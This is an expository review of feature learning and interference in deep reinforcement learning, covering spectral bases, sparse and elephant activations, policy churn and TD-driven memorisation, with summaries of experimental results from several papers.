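*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) lets the head weights change too, but assumes that they have always fully adapted to the current features. The agent predicts the discounted visits to every state under a fixed policy, and updates all states equally often. With Monte Carlo targets, it learns the top d singular vectors of M, the matrix of these discounted visits, which are the d features from which a linear head can best reconstruct M.

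TD targets favour features that span an invariant subspace of the transition matrix P, which means that averaging any of these features over the possible next states gives a combination of the same features. Such features suit bootstrapping because they can express the agent's prediction for the next state exactly. Le Lan and colleagues prove that, when the eigenvalues of P are real, TD learning is unstable at every invariant subspace spanned by eigenvectors except the one spanned by the top eigenvectors. A small disturbance therefore pushes the features away from any of the others. They don't prove that learning always reaches the top subspace.

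Monte Carlo and TD learning produce the same features if the transition matrix P is symmetric, as it is for a random walk in a maze where an agent that moves into a wall stays in place. An agent on its way to a goal rarely turns back, so its P is not symmetric and the features can differ. In a small four-state example, the TD features gave lower error than the Monte Carlo features when used for later TD learning, and their advantage grew as P became less symmetric.

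The features may also never settle. In the cycle from A to B to C, P has only one real eigenvector, and an agent with two features rotates them forever. This doesn't harm value learning, because all the rotated versions are equally good on average, as Le Lan and colleagues prove.

Simulations with random 50-state problems matched these predictions, but they used the same idealised updates as the proofs. The theory's largest departure from deep reinforcement learning is that it allows no generalisation between states. Each state has its own entry in a table of features, whereas an update to a real encoder changes the features of many states at once.

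*On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves results for two-layer ReLU networks, but only on a family of problems constructed for the purpose. The values in these problems depend on squares and products of the d observed numbers, and the network has to discover this pattern. After one informative TD update to the whole network, its average response to the pattern is 2(d + 1) times larger than if only the head had learned, or 22 times larger with ten observed numbers. The paper also shows that inaccurate estimates at a later step can start useful feature learning at earlier steps that have no reward. Bootstrapping can therefore build features before the values are accurate, but the proof does not show that those features are eigenvectors.

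### Do networks rediscover hand-designed bases?

An ordinary DQN agent predicts values for just one reward function, and these theorems give no reason to expect it to learn proto-value functions. The small grid from the start of this section shows the difference. For a random walk on it, the two smoothest eigenvectors after the constant one are

- a column feature, which is 1 on the right and −1 on the left
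- a row feature, which is 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom

Proto-value functions give the two symmetric cells opposite features, (1, −1) for the bottom right and (−1, 1) for the top left. But with the goal in the top right, the agent only needs the sum of the two features, which is 2 at the goal, 0 in both symmetric cells and −2 in the bottom left. A network trained on this reward can discard the difference between the symmetric cells, which fits what Halvagal and colleagues found for DQN in the labyrinth.

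Networks can learn features closer to proto-value functions if they are trained on a suitable objective. In *Proto-Value Networks*, Farebrother, Greaves and colleagues (2023) trained encoders on recorded Atari play without using the game's rewards. Exact game states rarely repeat, so they replaced visits to single states with visits to large sets of states. Each set contains the states for which a random network's output is above a threshold. The encoder learns by TD to predict how often an agent acting at random would visit each set.

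Farebrother and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a linear head for 3.75 million steps on the real rewards of 46 games. Their agents outperformed agents whose features came from four other sources, including random networks and imitation of the recorded play. They also outscored a standard DQN agent in 13 of the games, although it had trained for 50 million steps.

| Game | Proto-value network, linear head | DQN | Encoder pretrained on the game's rewards, linear head |
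|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 78,671 | 4,428 | 101,851 |
| Asterix | 15,401 | 2,953 | 13,096 |
| Pong | 20.1 | 11.5 | 21.0 |
| Breakout | 16.4 | 96.4 | 296.8 |
| Space Invaders | 871 | 1,466 | 28,808 |

The last column shows how much the features improve when the encoders are pretrained with the games' rewards. Agents using these encoders beat the proto-value networks in 39 of the 46 games. The scores for individual games are rough because they come from only one pretrained encoder per game and method.

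More predictions did not always produce better features, even though the theory is simplest with infinitely many. An encoder at twice the standard width did best with 10 sets of states, and one at eight times the standard width did best with 50 to 100. Farebrother and colleagues could not explain why adding more sets made the results worse. When they assigned images to sets with a hash function, which can separate two images that differ in a single pixel, the agents performed poorly. The random networks worked better, probably because they tend to put similar images in the same set.

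Farebrother and colleagues also plotted the features over the course of a game and found that successive states were close together, as they would be with proto-value functions. They did not measure how closely the features matched the eigenvectors. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), the eigenvectors are again an explicit training target. A network learns to estimate them from Atari images, and changes in these estimates can be used as extra rewards for the agent.

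In the most recent test of such a basis, *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features* (Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) uses eigenvectors of a random walk as base features. Each successor feature is its base feature multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ), where γ is the discount factor and λ is the eigenvalue, so the agent doesn't have to learn the successor features. When the goal moves, the agent only needs to learn new reward weights.

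Côté-Gauthier and colleagues tested agents in a maze of 84 cells, where the goal alternated between two locations every 250,000 steps. Agents with the eigenvector basis stayed close to the maximum return except for brief drops when the goal changed. DQN and SimpleSF, which learns successor features from images, lost most of their return at each change. DQN might have recovered quickly by adjusting its last layer if its encoder had contained a reusable map of the maze. But this result is only weak evidence about DQN's features, because the rest of the network kept training too, and the researchers emptied the replay buffer at every change of goal.

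The agents also had unequal information. One eigenvector agent received a frozen encoder that Côté-Gauthier and colleagues had trained to output the exact eigenvectors from images of every cell. The other received the number of its current cell instead of an image. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues say that a fair comparison would require learning the basis from images alone.

The method also makes the agent act on the values of a random walk, a weakness that better features would not fix. If the only way to the goal is a narrow corridor between pools of lava, a random walker would probably fall in. The corridor therefore gets a negative value, and the agent never enters it, even though it could walk straight through. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues removed the lava from their maze for this reason.

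## Why does learning in one state disturb others, and do sparse features prevent it?

With fixed features and a linear value function, an update at state s changes the value of another state s′ by αδ φ(s)·φ(s′), so states whose features don't overlap can't disturb each other. In a deep network, the encoder trains together with the head, so an update at s can also change the features of s′, and therefore its value, even if the two states' features didn't overlap before the update.

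### The update formula for a whole network

Let ∇V(s) be the gradient of V(s) with respect to every weight in the network, in the encoder as well as the head. A TD update at s adds αδ∇V(s) to the weights. If the step is small, the value of s′ changes by approximately

αδ ∇V(s)·∇V(s′)

This is the linear formula with gradients in place of features. Researchers call the inner product of the two gradients the neural tangent kernel (NTK).

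Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, worked it out for a network with one hidden layer. Let x and x′ be the inputs for the two states. In state s, hidden unit i has output hᵢ(s), and its activation function has slope kᵢ(s) at that point. The head gives the unit a weight uᵢ. Then

∇V(s)·∇V(s′) = Σ hᵢ(s)hᵢ(s′) + (x·x′ + 1) Σ uᵢ² kᵢ(s)kᵢ(s′)

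(The last line of the published proof moves uᵢ² outside the sum, which is a mistake, but the argument doesn't need that step.)

The first term is the feature overlap φ(s)·φ(s′), which comes from training the head. The second term comes from training the encoder, so a fixed basis doesn't have it. It depends on the units' slopes rather than their outputs, and a unit with zero output can still have a slope.

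Lan and colleagues illustrate this with tanh. Suppose a network has one input and one hidden unit, with weights that make V(x) = tanh(x). State s has input 0 and feature 0, while state s′ has input 1 and a feature of about 0.76, so the overlap is zero. But the slope of tanh is 1 at s and 0.42 at s′, so the encoder term is (0 × 1 + 1) × 1 × 0.42 = 0.42. With α = 0.1 and a TD error of 1, the update raises the unit's bias, which shifts the whole curve and raises V(s) by about 0.1 and V(s′) by about 0.04.

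Tanh is an unfavourable case because its slope is steepest where its output is zero. A ReLU unit that is off has zero output and zero slope, so in a network with one hidden layer, two states with no active unit in common don't affect each other. But the slope jumps to 1 as soon as the unit switches on. A unit that outputs 0.01 in both states adds only 0.0001 to the feature overlap but adds its full uᵢ²(x·x′ + 1) to the encoder term. With more hidden layers, sparse features in the last one don't stop two states from sharing weights in earlier layers.

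### Measuring interference by the damage it does

The gradient inner product predicts how far an update spreads, but not whether the spread does harm. In *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, Liu, White and colleagues (2020) therefore defined interference as the drop in the agent's expected return after an update. Measuring this drop takes many simulated episodes before and after each update, so they also proposed a substitute that uses TD errors and needs less computation. The two measures correlated well in both of their test tasks.

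Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, made the cheaper version their main measure. They keep a varied sample of past transitions and compute the TD errors on it just before and just after an update:

update interference = max(average of (δ² after − δ² before), 0)

Suppose the sample has three transitions, and an update changes their errors from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The average squared error rises from 0.100 to 0.113, so the interference is 0.013. Interference counts only increases in this average, so if the third error had stayed at 0.1, the average would have fallen to 0.087 and the interference would be zero, even though the second error doubled.

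TD errors can also rise because the targets have moved. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues studied a version of DQN that keeps both the target network and the policy that collects data fixed for 100 to 400 updates at a time. They averaged the interference within each period and reported the mean over the worst tenth of periods, since a few bad ones can ruin an agent.

The paper also tests whether agents with more interference in this sense behave worse. It trained 360 agents with target networks and 360 without on CartPole and on Acrobot, varying the buffer size, the width of the hidden layers and the length of the periods. For each agent it also measured degradation, how far performance fell below its earlier best, again in the worst tenth of periods. Interference and degradation were strongly correlated among agents with target networks, although the paper shows this only as a scatter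 plot and gives no coefficient. Most agents without target networks were so unstable that there was little learning for interference to disturb.

Interference and degradation could be correlated because a third factor, such as poor exploration, causes both. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by training networks so that their next several updates would lower TD errors across the sample. Without target networks, this reduced interference and degradation, and on Acrobot it made failing agents reasonably good. Giving the ordinary agents batches 10 to 40 times larger did not have this effect. But the new objective rewards helpful generalisation as well as penalising harmful interference, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

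### Two rooms with opposite solutions

The clearest comparison between a fixed basis and a network uses an environment with two unconnected rooms, built to provoke interference. In the 2020 version, the agent must go up and right in the first room, and down and left in the second. Its input is its position and a 0 or 1 for the room, so it always has the information to tell the rooms apart.

Liu and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 steps in room 1, just long enough to learn a nearly optimal policy. They then moved the agents to room 2 for 70,000 steps, far longer than necessary, and finally back to room 1. Q-learning with tile coding had lost nothing. DQN did badly on its return, and how badly depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With RMSProp, it never recovered the optimal policy. With Adam, it relearned room 1 more slowly than an agent starting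 from scratch.

In the 2023 version, each room is a 20 by 20 grid and the agent changes rooms a third of the way through training. Liu and colleagues tested the agent in room 1 throughout. DQN's performance in room 1 collapsed while it trained in room 2, but the tile-coding agent's stayed high.

The result arises because the inputs for the same position in the two rooms differ in only one of three numbers, so a network starts out treating the two states as similar. The tile coder has a separate set of tiles for each room, so the two states have no overlap. The designer built in this separation, so the agent didn't have to discover it. If both rooms had the same solution, the tile-coding agent would have to learn it twice, while a network could reuse what it had learned.

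### Damage from the head and from the encoder

The two terms of the network formula come from different weights, so we can measure the harm from each separately. On CartPole, Liu and colleagues updated the encoder and the head in turn and measured the fall in expected return after each update. The table gives the average fall over the worst tenth of updates.

| Agent | Encoder updates | Head updates |
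|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 5.05 | 18.23 |
| Smaller step size for the head | 3.83 | 14.05 |
| Sparse features | 3.48 | 5.09 |

Most of the interference came from the head. Training the network to have sparse features cut the head's interference by 72 percent and the encoder's by 31 percent. This fits the formula, since sparsity directly affects only the feature overlap. The agent's control score improved much less, from about 84 to 90.

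### Policy churn

Interference also affects how often an agent's preferred action changes. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) counted the states in which the highest-valued action changed after a single update. In DoubleDQN, a close relative of DQN, it changed in about 9 percent of states per update, averaged over 15 Atari games. In R2D2, a larger agent with a memory, it changed in about 6 percent. DoubleDQN trains on batches of 32 transitions, so nearly all of these changes happened in states that weren't in the batch.

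DQN's preferred actions change much faster than specialists expected. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10 percent of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number is about 1. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. By comparison, a network learning to classify handwritten digits changes its label for an average image about 10 times in total.

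Much of this change serves no purpose. In Pong, each update still changed about 5 percent of the preferred actions after the agent's play had become practically optimal. One reason is that the best two actions often have almost the same value. If they are worth 1.00 and 1.01, a disturbance of 0.02 can swap them, and the swap may barely affect performance. An algorithm that deliberately widens these gaps reduced churn substantially.

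Schaul and colleagues then tested other explanations on agents already trained for 50 million frames. Churn stayed high when the data came from a fixed policy and when complete returns replaced bootstrapped targets. Only switching from deep to linear learning greatly reduced it. This suggests that the encoder causes much of the churn, whereas on CartPole the head caused most of the lost return. The two findings are compatible because churn includes every change of action, even harmless ones, while the CartPole measure includes only lost return.

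Churn can even help an agent explore, because an agent whose preferences keep changing tries many different things. DQN agents normally take occasional random actions to explore. When Schaul and colleagues removed these random actions, the agents still learned well in many games. When they also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour, by letting the rarely updated target network choose the actions, performance collapsed in most games. Exploration needs far less churn than DQN produces, though, since agents kept most of the benefit when the network choosing their actions was refreshed only about every 1,000 updates.

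*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how the harm can build up in agents that learn both values and a policy. Unintended changes in the values alter the policy, the changed policy alters the values the agent should learn, and both changes bias later updates.

### Tile coding the inputs

The simplest remedy changes only the network's input. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues (2020) tile-coded the observations and trained an ordinary ReLU network on the result in *Improving Performance in Reinforcement Learning by Breaking Generalization in Neural Networks*. In mountain car, eight grids of 4 by 4 tiles turn position and velocity into 128 zeros and ones. They also tried a cruder method that bins each variable separately, which gives 40 inputs.

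Tile-coding the inputs should help because of the factor x·x′ + 1 in the encoder term. With tile-coded inputs, x·x′ is the number of tiles two states share. The factor is 9 for a state paired with itself and 1 for two distant states, so it weights the encoder term towards nearby states from the start. With raw inputs, each unit in the first layer is active on one whole side of a line through the state space. In heat maps of trained networks, units responded this broadly with raw inputs, while some units responded much more locally with tile-coded inputs.

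The experiments covered control in mountain car and Acrobot, and value prediction in mountain car. Ghiassian and colleagues tested five learners, ranging from plain gradient descent to a DQN-like system with a replay buffer, Adam and a target network, with 30 runs for each setting. In most cases the recoded inputs sped up learning and gave an equal or better final result, and they never made performance worse. The agents also tolerated a wider range of step sizes. The paper shows the size of these gains only as curves, but they were statistically significant.

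It is less certain that lower interference caused the gains. Ghiassian and colleagues measured interference only in the prediction task, as the cosine similarity between the gradients of different states. Both recodings lowered it. Adding hidden units, from 5 up to 75, also lowered it, but in the 2023 experiments wider layers of 64 to 512 units had more interference. The two sets of experiments differed in how they measured interference as well as in layer size, since cosine similarity ignores both the length of the gradients and whether a change does harm.

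Tiling all the variables jointly also brings back the growth in the number of features that limits tile coding. Binning each variable separately avoids this, but these experiments don't show that it works for large inputs. Ghiassian and colleagues expect it to be needed less with images, because convolutional layers already control how the network generalises across the screen.

### Learning sparse features

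A second approach trains the network to produce sparse features. Liu, Kumaraswamy and colleagues (2018), in *The Utility of Sparse Representations for Control in Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty for every hidden unit whose average output m exceeds a chosen level β:

penalty = log(m/β) + β/m − 1 if m > β, and 0 otherwise

With β = 0.1, a unit with an average output of 0.2 has a penalty of about 0.19, and a unit at or below 0.1 has none. A two-sided penalty, which also pushed units below β up towards it, made the features in several tasks less sparse than those of an ordinary network.

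Liu and colleagues trained the encoder on data from a fixed exploratory policy, then froze it. A new agent learned only a linear head, one step at a time, without a replay buffer or target network. The four tasks were mountain car, puddle world, Acrobot and Catcher, a game of catching falling objects. On all four, agents with sparse features did about as well as agents with tile coding, while agents with features from an ordinary network of the same size did poorly and, in Catcher, learned nothing.

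To check how local the features were, Liu and colleagues picked five scattered states in puddle world and counted how many of the 256 features were active in both members of each pair:

| Training method | Shared active features |
|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 8.8 |
| Dropout (randomly switching units off) | 31.2 |
| Ordinary network | 54.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 111.5 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 142.5 |

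The two methods with the least overlap were the only network methods that worked in this task. In the networks with more overlap, the value estimates for the five states tended to drop together, as one would expect if updates in one place were lowering values everywhere. But more sparsity isn't always better. Agents using another method did badly in Catcher, where only 2 to 3 percent of their features were active.

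This is good evidence that feature overlap can ruin learning. Freezing the encoder removed the encoder term, so the experiment could not test that term's effect. The method also needs a batch of data that covers the environment before the agent starts learning its task.

### Fuzzy tiling activations

Pan, Banman and White (2019), in *Fuzzy Tiling Activations*, get sparse features without a penalty or any pretraining. Their activation function, FTA, takes the single number z that a unit computes and spreads it over k bins, much as tile coding does with a state variable. The bins are δ wide (here δ is a width and not a TD error) and start at the points c = (c₁, …, cₖ). For each bin, let

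distance = max(cᵢ − z, 0) + max(z − δ − cᵢ, 0)

which is zero if z lies in the bin and otherwise measures how far outside it z is. The output for the bin is

1 − distance if distance < η, and 0 otherwise

With η = 0, one bin outputs 1 and the others output 0. A small change in z then has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the layers below can't learn. A positive η lets nearby bins respond partially, so their outputs change with z and the gradient is not zero.

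For example, four bins between 0 and 1 give δ = 0.25 and c = (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75). For z = 0.3, the distances are 0.05, 0, 0.2 and 0.45. For z = 0.9, they are 0.65, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.

| η | Output for z = 0.3 | Output for z = 0.9 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 0.1 | (0.95, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| 0.25 | (0.95, 1, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0, 0.85, 1) | 0.68 |

In the last row, η equals the bin width, δ. Pan and colleagues recommend this value, which is the smallest that guarantees a gradient everywhere in the range. It causes some overlap, which looks large here only because there are so few bins. They prove that at most 2⌊η/δ⌋ + 3 bins per unit are nonzero (the brackets mean rounding down), whatever the network has learned. With η = δ, at most 5 bins are nonzero, and usually 3. Their agents used 20 bins for each of 64 units, or 1,280 features, so at least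 three quarters of the features are always zero.

Pan and colleagues compared DQN with and without FTA on mountain car, CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander, with 20 runs each. On the first three tasks, FTA agents learned clearly better than ordinary ones and usually varied less from run to run. They did best without a target network, while ordinary DQN generally failed without one. An ordinary network with 1,280 units in its last hidden layer did not match them, so having more features does not explain the gain. Other ways of making features sparse or local, including radial basis functions inside the network, worked on some tasks but not consistently, even though Pan and colleagues tuned them for each task and kept FTA's settings fixed. As with tile-coded inputs, the paper reports these results as learning curves.

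In LunarLander, the exception, FTA and ordinary DQN performed about equally because the bins covered the range from −20 to 20. Most values of z landed in the same few bins, which left many features unused and increased the overlap. A range of −1 to 1 worked much better, but a range of −0.01 to 0.01 performed poorly again despite little overlap. Pan and colleagues think the agent then generalised too little, so interference can also be too weak.

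### Elephant activations

FTA limits the feature overlap, but wherever its bins have a slope, the encoder term remains. Lan and colleagues designed an activation function to make both terms small:

elephant(z) = h / (1 + |z/a|^d)

It is a bump of height h around zero. The number a sets its width and d the steepness of its sides. With h = 1, a = 1 and d = 4, the output is 1 at z = 0, 0.5 at z = 1 and 0.01 at z = 3. The slope at z = 3 is only about 0.02 in size, whereas a ReLU unit has a slope of 1 for every positive input. (The name comes from the saying that an elephant never forgets, and from the elephant-shaped curve in *The Little Prince*.)

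As d grows, the bump approaches a box of width 2a. Lan and colleagues prove that, in this limit, learning in one state doesn't affect another if every hidden unit's z differs between the two states by more than 2a. This is a strong condition, since a single unit with similar z values in both states violates it, and the proof covers only networks with one hidden layer.

In their first test, which involves no agent, a network with 1,000 hidden units is trained on 200 points of a sine wave, going from left to right and using each point only once. The network must then reproduce the whole wave.

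| Activation or method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.473 |
| Tanh | 0.446 |
| Sparsity penalty of Liu and colleagues (2018) | 0.406 |
| Elephant | 0.008 |

A network that always output zero would have an error of about 0.5, so the other methods retained almost nothing of the wave. The sparsity penalty helped only slightly. The encoder was training this time, so the result supports the claim that sparse features alone are not enough. Lan and colleagues also changed the target value at one point after training. The elephant network's curve changed mainly around that point, while the ReLU network's curve changed everywhere.

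### Do replay buffers and target networks already solve the problem?

DQN already works with a replay buffer and a target network, so these experiments may mostly show interference in agents that lack this standard protection. The evidence gives this objection some support. In Ghiassian and colleagues' prediction task, the learner with replay, Adam and a target network had much less interference than plain gradient descent, even on raw inputs. When Liu and colleagues added their interference-reducing objective to agents with target networks, it still helped notably on CartPole but only slightly on Acrobot.

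A replay buffer repairs the damage by training on old transitions again, but it doesn't prevent an update from affecting other states. With a million transitions in the buffer and batches of 32, each is sampled about once every 31,000 updates, and the network can change a lot in between. The churn of 9 percent per update occurred in agents that had both a large buffer and a target network.

Lan and colleagues trained DQN with replay buffers of between 32 and 10,000 transitions on mountain car, Acrobot, Catcher and Pixelcopter, a flying game. As the buffer shrank, performance dropped significantly with ReLU, tanh, FTA and two other activation functions that produce sparse features. With elephant units, it remained high on all four tasks. This suggests that a large buffer masks much of the interference between states, and that elephant units can replace some of that memory.

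Lan and colleagues also ran a harder test of whether local features still help when memory is plentiful. They trained DQN and Rainbow agents on ten Atari games with a buffer of a million transitions. Rainbow is a later algorithm that combines DQN with several improvements. The table shows six of the games, with scores averaged over five runs.

| Game | DQN: ReLU | DQN: FTA | DQN: elephant | Rainbow: ReLU | Rainbow: elephant |
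|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 309 | 203 | 912 | 300 | 402 |
| Frostbite | 3,074 | 2,613 | 6,001 | 2,825 | 3,961 |
| Phoenix | 4,346 | 14,055 | 11,110 | 6,442 | 26,033 |
| River Raid | 9,560 | 6,875 | 14,339 | 10,054 | 9,563 |
| Bowling | 44 | 20 | 44 | 27 | 24 |
| Double Dunk | −1.9 | −2.2 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 |

With DQN, elephant units had a higher average score than ReLU in eight of the ten games, and some of the gains were large. With Rainbow, they scored higher in five games and lower in five, although most of the losses were small. Lan and colleagues conclude that elephant units significantly surpass the alternatives even with a large buffer, which is fair for DQN but too strong for Rainbow.

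The elephant networks differed from the others in more than the shape of the activation. Lan and colleagues normalised the inputs to the elephant units, let the height and width of each bump adapt during training and, in DQN, spread out the starting biases. Any of these changes might account for part of the gain. FTA did worse than ReLU in eight of the ten games with DQN, but it used the range from −20 to 20 that had already caused trouble in LunarLander, so the poor results may be due more to that range than to FTA itself.

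With a target network, the agent learns from out-of-date estimates, which is probably why FTA agents did better without one. The evidence that target networks reduce interference is mixed. In the 2020 experiments, they reduced it in the two-room environment but increased it on CartPole, while in the 2023 experiments they reduced it on CartPole as well. However, the 2020 study measured interference by lost return, and the 2023 study measured it by TD errors. Buffer size made little difference in the 2020 study, but the largest buffer tested held only 2,000 transitions.

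Nearly all of this evidence comes from value-based methods. Lan and colleagues also tested elephant units in two policy-gradient methods on six simulated robot tasks. With PPO, elephant units did better than the usual tanh units on most tasks. With soft actor-critic, which learns from a replay buffer as DQN does, they performed about as well as ReLU on four tasks, slightly worse on one and much better on one. Neither unit was clearly better overall even when the buffer was cut from a million transitions to 10,000.

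## Do deep reinforcement learning agents generalise too much or too little?

Tile-coded inputs, sparse features and elephant units all limit how far an update spreads, and they often help agents learn. This suggests that ordinary networks generalise too much. However, two studies of larger networks suggest that these generalise too little. Bengio and colleagues found that TD learning updates did little to improve predictions in nearby states. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that DQN agents came to update their values almost like a lookup table, which learns each state separately.

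If networks already behave like lookup tables, making their features more local could make them perform even worse in states they have never seen.

### A comparison with supervised learning

Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game to compare TD learning with supervised learning, where a network trains on correct answers. The agent first sees an 8 by 8 pixel window at the centre of an otherwise hidden image. It can move the window to reveal more of the image, or name one of ten classes. The episode ends when it names the right class or after 20 steps. The researchers trained supervised classifiers, value-based agents and policy-gradient agents with the same network designs, on training sets of 20 to 50,000 images.

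They then measured each network's generalisation gap, which is how much worse it performs on new images than on its training images. They compared this gap with the inner product of the gradients of the network's output for two inputs. This inner product appears in the update formula for a whole network and measures how far an update for one input spreads to the other, whether or not that does harm.

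Less interference went with a smaller generalisation gap among classifiers, with a correlation above 0.9, but with a larger gap among value-based agents. This negative correlation tended to be strong when Bengio and colleagues compared agents trained on the same, sufficiently large number of images, but too weak to show a clear trend when they pooled all the training set sizes. They conclude that value networks with little interference have often memorised their training data.

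Bootstrapping may not be the only reason for the contrast. Networks trained without it to predict ordinary numbers, such as house prices, also showed a weak negative correlation in the pooled data, so part of the contrast could come from predicting numbers instead of classes. The number of training images also explained the gap far better than interference did.

### What an update does to neighbouring states

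Bengio and colleagues found more direct evidence in the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man, Asterix and Seaquest. They measured how an update changed the squared TD error in states up to 30 steps earlier or later in the game. When the network learned from fixed targets, such as the values of an agent that had already finished training, the errors also fell in the surrounding states, especially within ten steps. With Q-learning, the improvement in those states was more than ten times smaller and faded faster. With two of the four optimisers, errors in those states rose slightly.

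These figures are averages, so a value near zero could mean that updates don't reach the neighbours, or that they help some and harm others. Bengio and colleagues give an example of how bootstrapping can cause the second problem. Suppose there are no rewards and no discounting, and a network assigns these values to six successive states:

- 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6: each TD error is 1, so an update that raises all the values together reduces every error.
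- 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2: the TD errors alternate between 1 and −1, so an update that raises all the values together is right for only half of the states.

Even when temporal-difference (TD) errors are equally large, a network can benefit from spreading its updates across nearby states only if their errors have the same sign. In Ms. Pac-Man, networks performed much worse if their updates spread widely and the TD errors of nearby states often had opposite signs.

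Relying less on bootstrapping should reduce the problem. TD(λ) is a version of TD learning that averages targets based on one step of reward, two steps, and so on. The designer sets λ from 0, which gives ordinary TD learning, to 1, which gives complete returns. As Bengio and colleagues raised λ in Ms. Pac-Man, the gradients of nearby states became more similar and updates to one state helped its neighbours more. The game and the recorded play stayed the same, so this is good evidence that bootstrapping itself limits useful generalisation.

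### Why TD learning fits rough patterns first

Lyle and colleagues explain the effect with the eigenvectors of the transition matrix P. (From here on, λ is an eigenvalue again.) Suppose γ is 0.99 and every value estimate is too high by 1. The bootstrapped target is too high by 0.99, so the TD error is only −0.01 and the estimates barely change. Now suppose the errors alternate, so that a state whose value is too high by 1 always leads to one whose value is too low by 1. The first state's target is too low by 0.99, so its TD error is −1.99.

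In general, if the errors form an eigenvector of P, averaging them over the possible next states multiplies them by λ. The target's error is then γλ times the state's own error, and the TD error is −(1 − γλ) times it. The error shrinks in proportion to its own size, which gives the formula that Lyle and Rowland had derived for the share that remains after time t:

exp(−t(1 − γλ))

| Eigenvalue λ | Pattern of errors | Rate, 1 − γλ | Time to halve | Squared TD error if the error is 1 |
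|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same in every state | 0.01 | 69 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | Averages to zero over next states | 1 | 0.69 | 1 |
| −1 | Alternates at every step | 1.99 | 0.35 | 3.96 |

The alternating error shrinks 199 times as fast as the constant one and contributes about 40,000 times as much to the squared TD error. TD learning therefore fits sharp differences between successive states first and the overall level of the values last. In supervised learning, by contrast, neural networks tend to learn broad patterns before details.

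Lyle and colleagues argue that this order has a lasting effect on the features. To fit rapidly varying early targets, a network has to separate states that it would otherwise treat alike, and it may keep them separate after the targets become smoother. They tested part of this argument by training networks first on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function. The networks fitted the training states but predicted poorly for the states in between.

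The formula strictly applies only to a table of values. For networks, Lyle and colleagues add an argument about finite step sizes, but part of it favours similar gradients in successive states. They acknowledge that this seems at odds with table-like updates. The case for memorisation in real agents therefore rests mainly on measurements.

### Update rank

To measure how table-like an agent is, Lyle and colleagues sample a set of transitions and try an update on each one separately, starting from the same weights every time. They record the results in a matrix:

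Aᵢⱼ = value of state j after update i − value of state j before it

The update rank is the number of singular values of A that are more than a tenth of the largest. In a table, each update changes one state, so the rank equals the number of states sampled. If every update changes all the values in the same proportions, the rank is 1.

The three-cell corridor from the discussion of measurement shows how update rank differs from the effective rank of the features. With a linear head and equal TD errors, the entries of A are proportional to the inner products of the feature vectors. For the tile code, the singular values of A are in the proportions 3.41, 2 and 0.59, so the update rank is 3. For the dense code, they are in the proportions 19, 1 and 1, so the update rank is 1. Both codes have an effective rank of 3.

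In Atari games with frequent rewards, DQN agents started with a low update rank, which rose well above that of a randomly initialised network within the first few million frames. Agents that received no reward kept a low rank, as the theory predicts, because their targets had no sharp differences to fit.

Lyle and colleagues then studied policy-gradient methods on Procgen, training agents on ten levels of each game. They compared PPO, whose policy and value heads shared an encoder, with DAAC, which used a separate network for each. Early in training, DAAC's value network had the highest update rank in every game. The policy networks had the lowest ranks at first, but sometimes overtook DAAC's value network later.

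The gap between policy and value networks is hard to interpret because the entries of A measure different things. For a value network, each entry is a change in value, which can be positive or negative, while for a policy network it is the size of the change in the action probabilities, which is never negative. Dropping the signs can lower the rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has rank 2, but without the minus sign its rank is 1. Comparing the two methods' value networks avoids this problem and still suggests that training on TD errors alone makes updates more table-like.

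*Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that a policy is often easier to express than a value function in a given set of features. In a long corridor, for instance, the best action can be the same everywhere while the value changes at every step.

A low update rank does not guarantee good performance on new levels either. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that algorithms such as PPO perform significantly differently on training and test levels in all 16 Procgen games. More varied training can help a lot, as it did in CoinRun. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) cites an earlier result in which PPO performed almost perfectly in unseen environments after 2.5 billion training steps.

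### Distillation as a remedy

If unstable early targets cause memorisation, a fresh network (the student) trained only on the outputs of the finished agent (the teacher) should generalise better. This method is called distillation.

Lyle and colleagues first distilled DQN agents on four Atari games, training student networks to imitate them. They then added noise to the screen, or blended two screens together, and checked whether each network still chose the same action. Students were more consistent than their teachers, especially if they had learned to copy the teacher's actions instead of its values. The students that copied actions also matched or nearly matched the teacher's score in three of the four games.

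The Procgen experiment tested whether distillation also helps on new levels. The students learned to reproduce the action probabilities of PPO teachers on experience the teachers had collected. The students' generalisation gap was no larger than the teachers', and they scored significantly higher on new levels in Bigfish, Caveflyer, Chaser, Climber and Bossfight.

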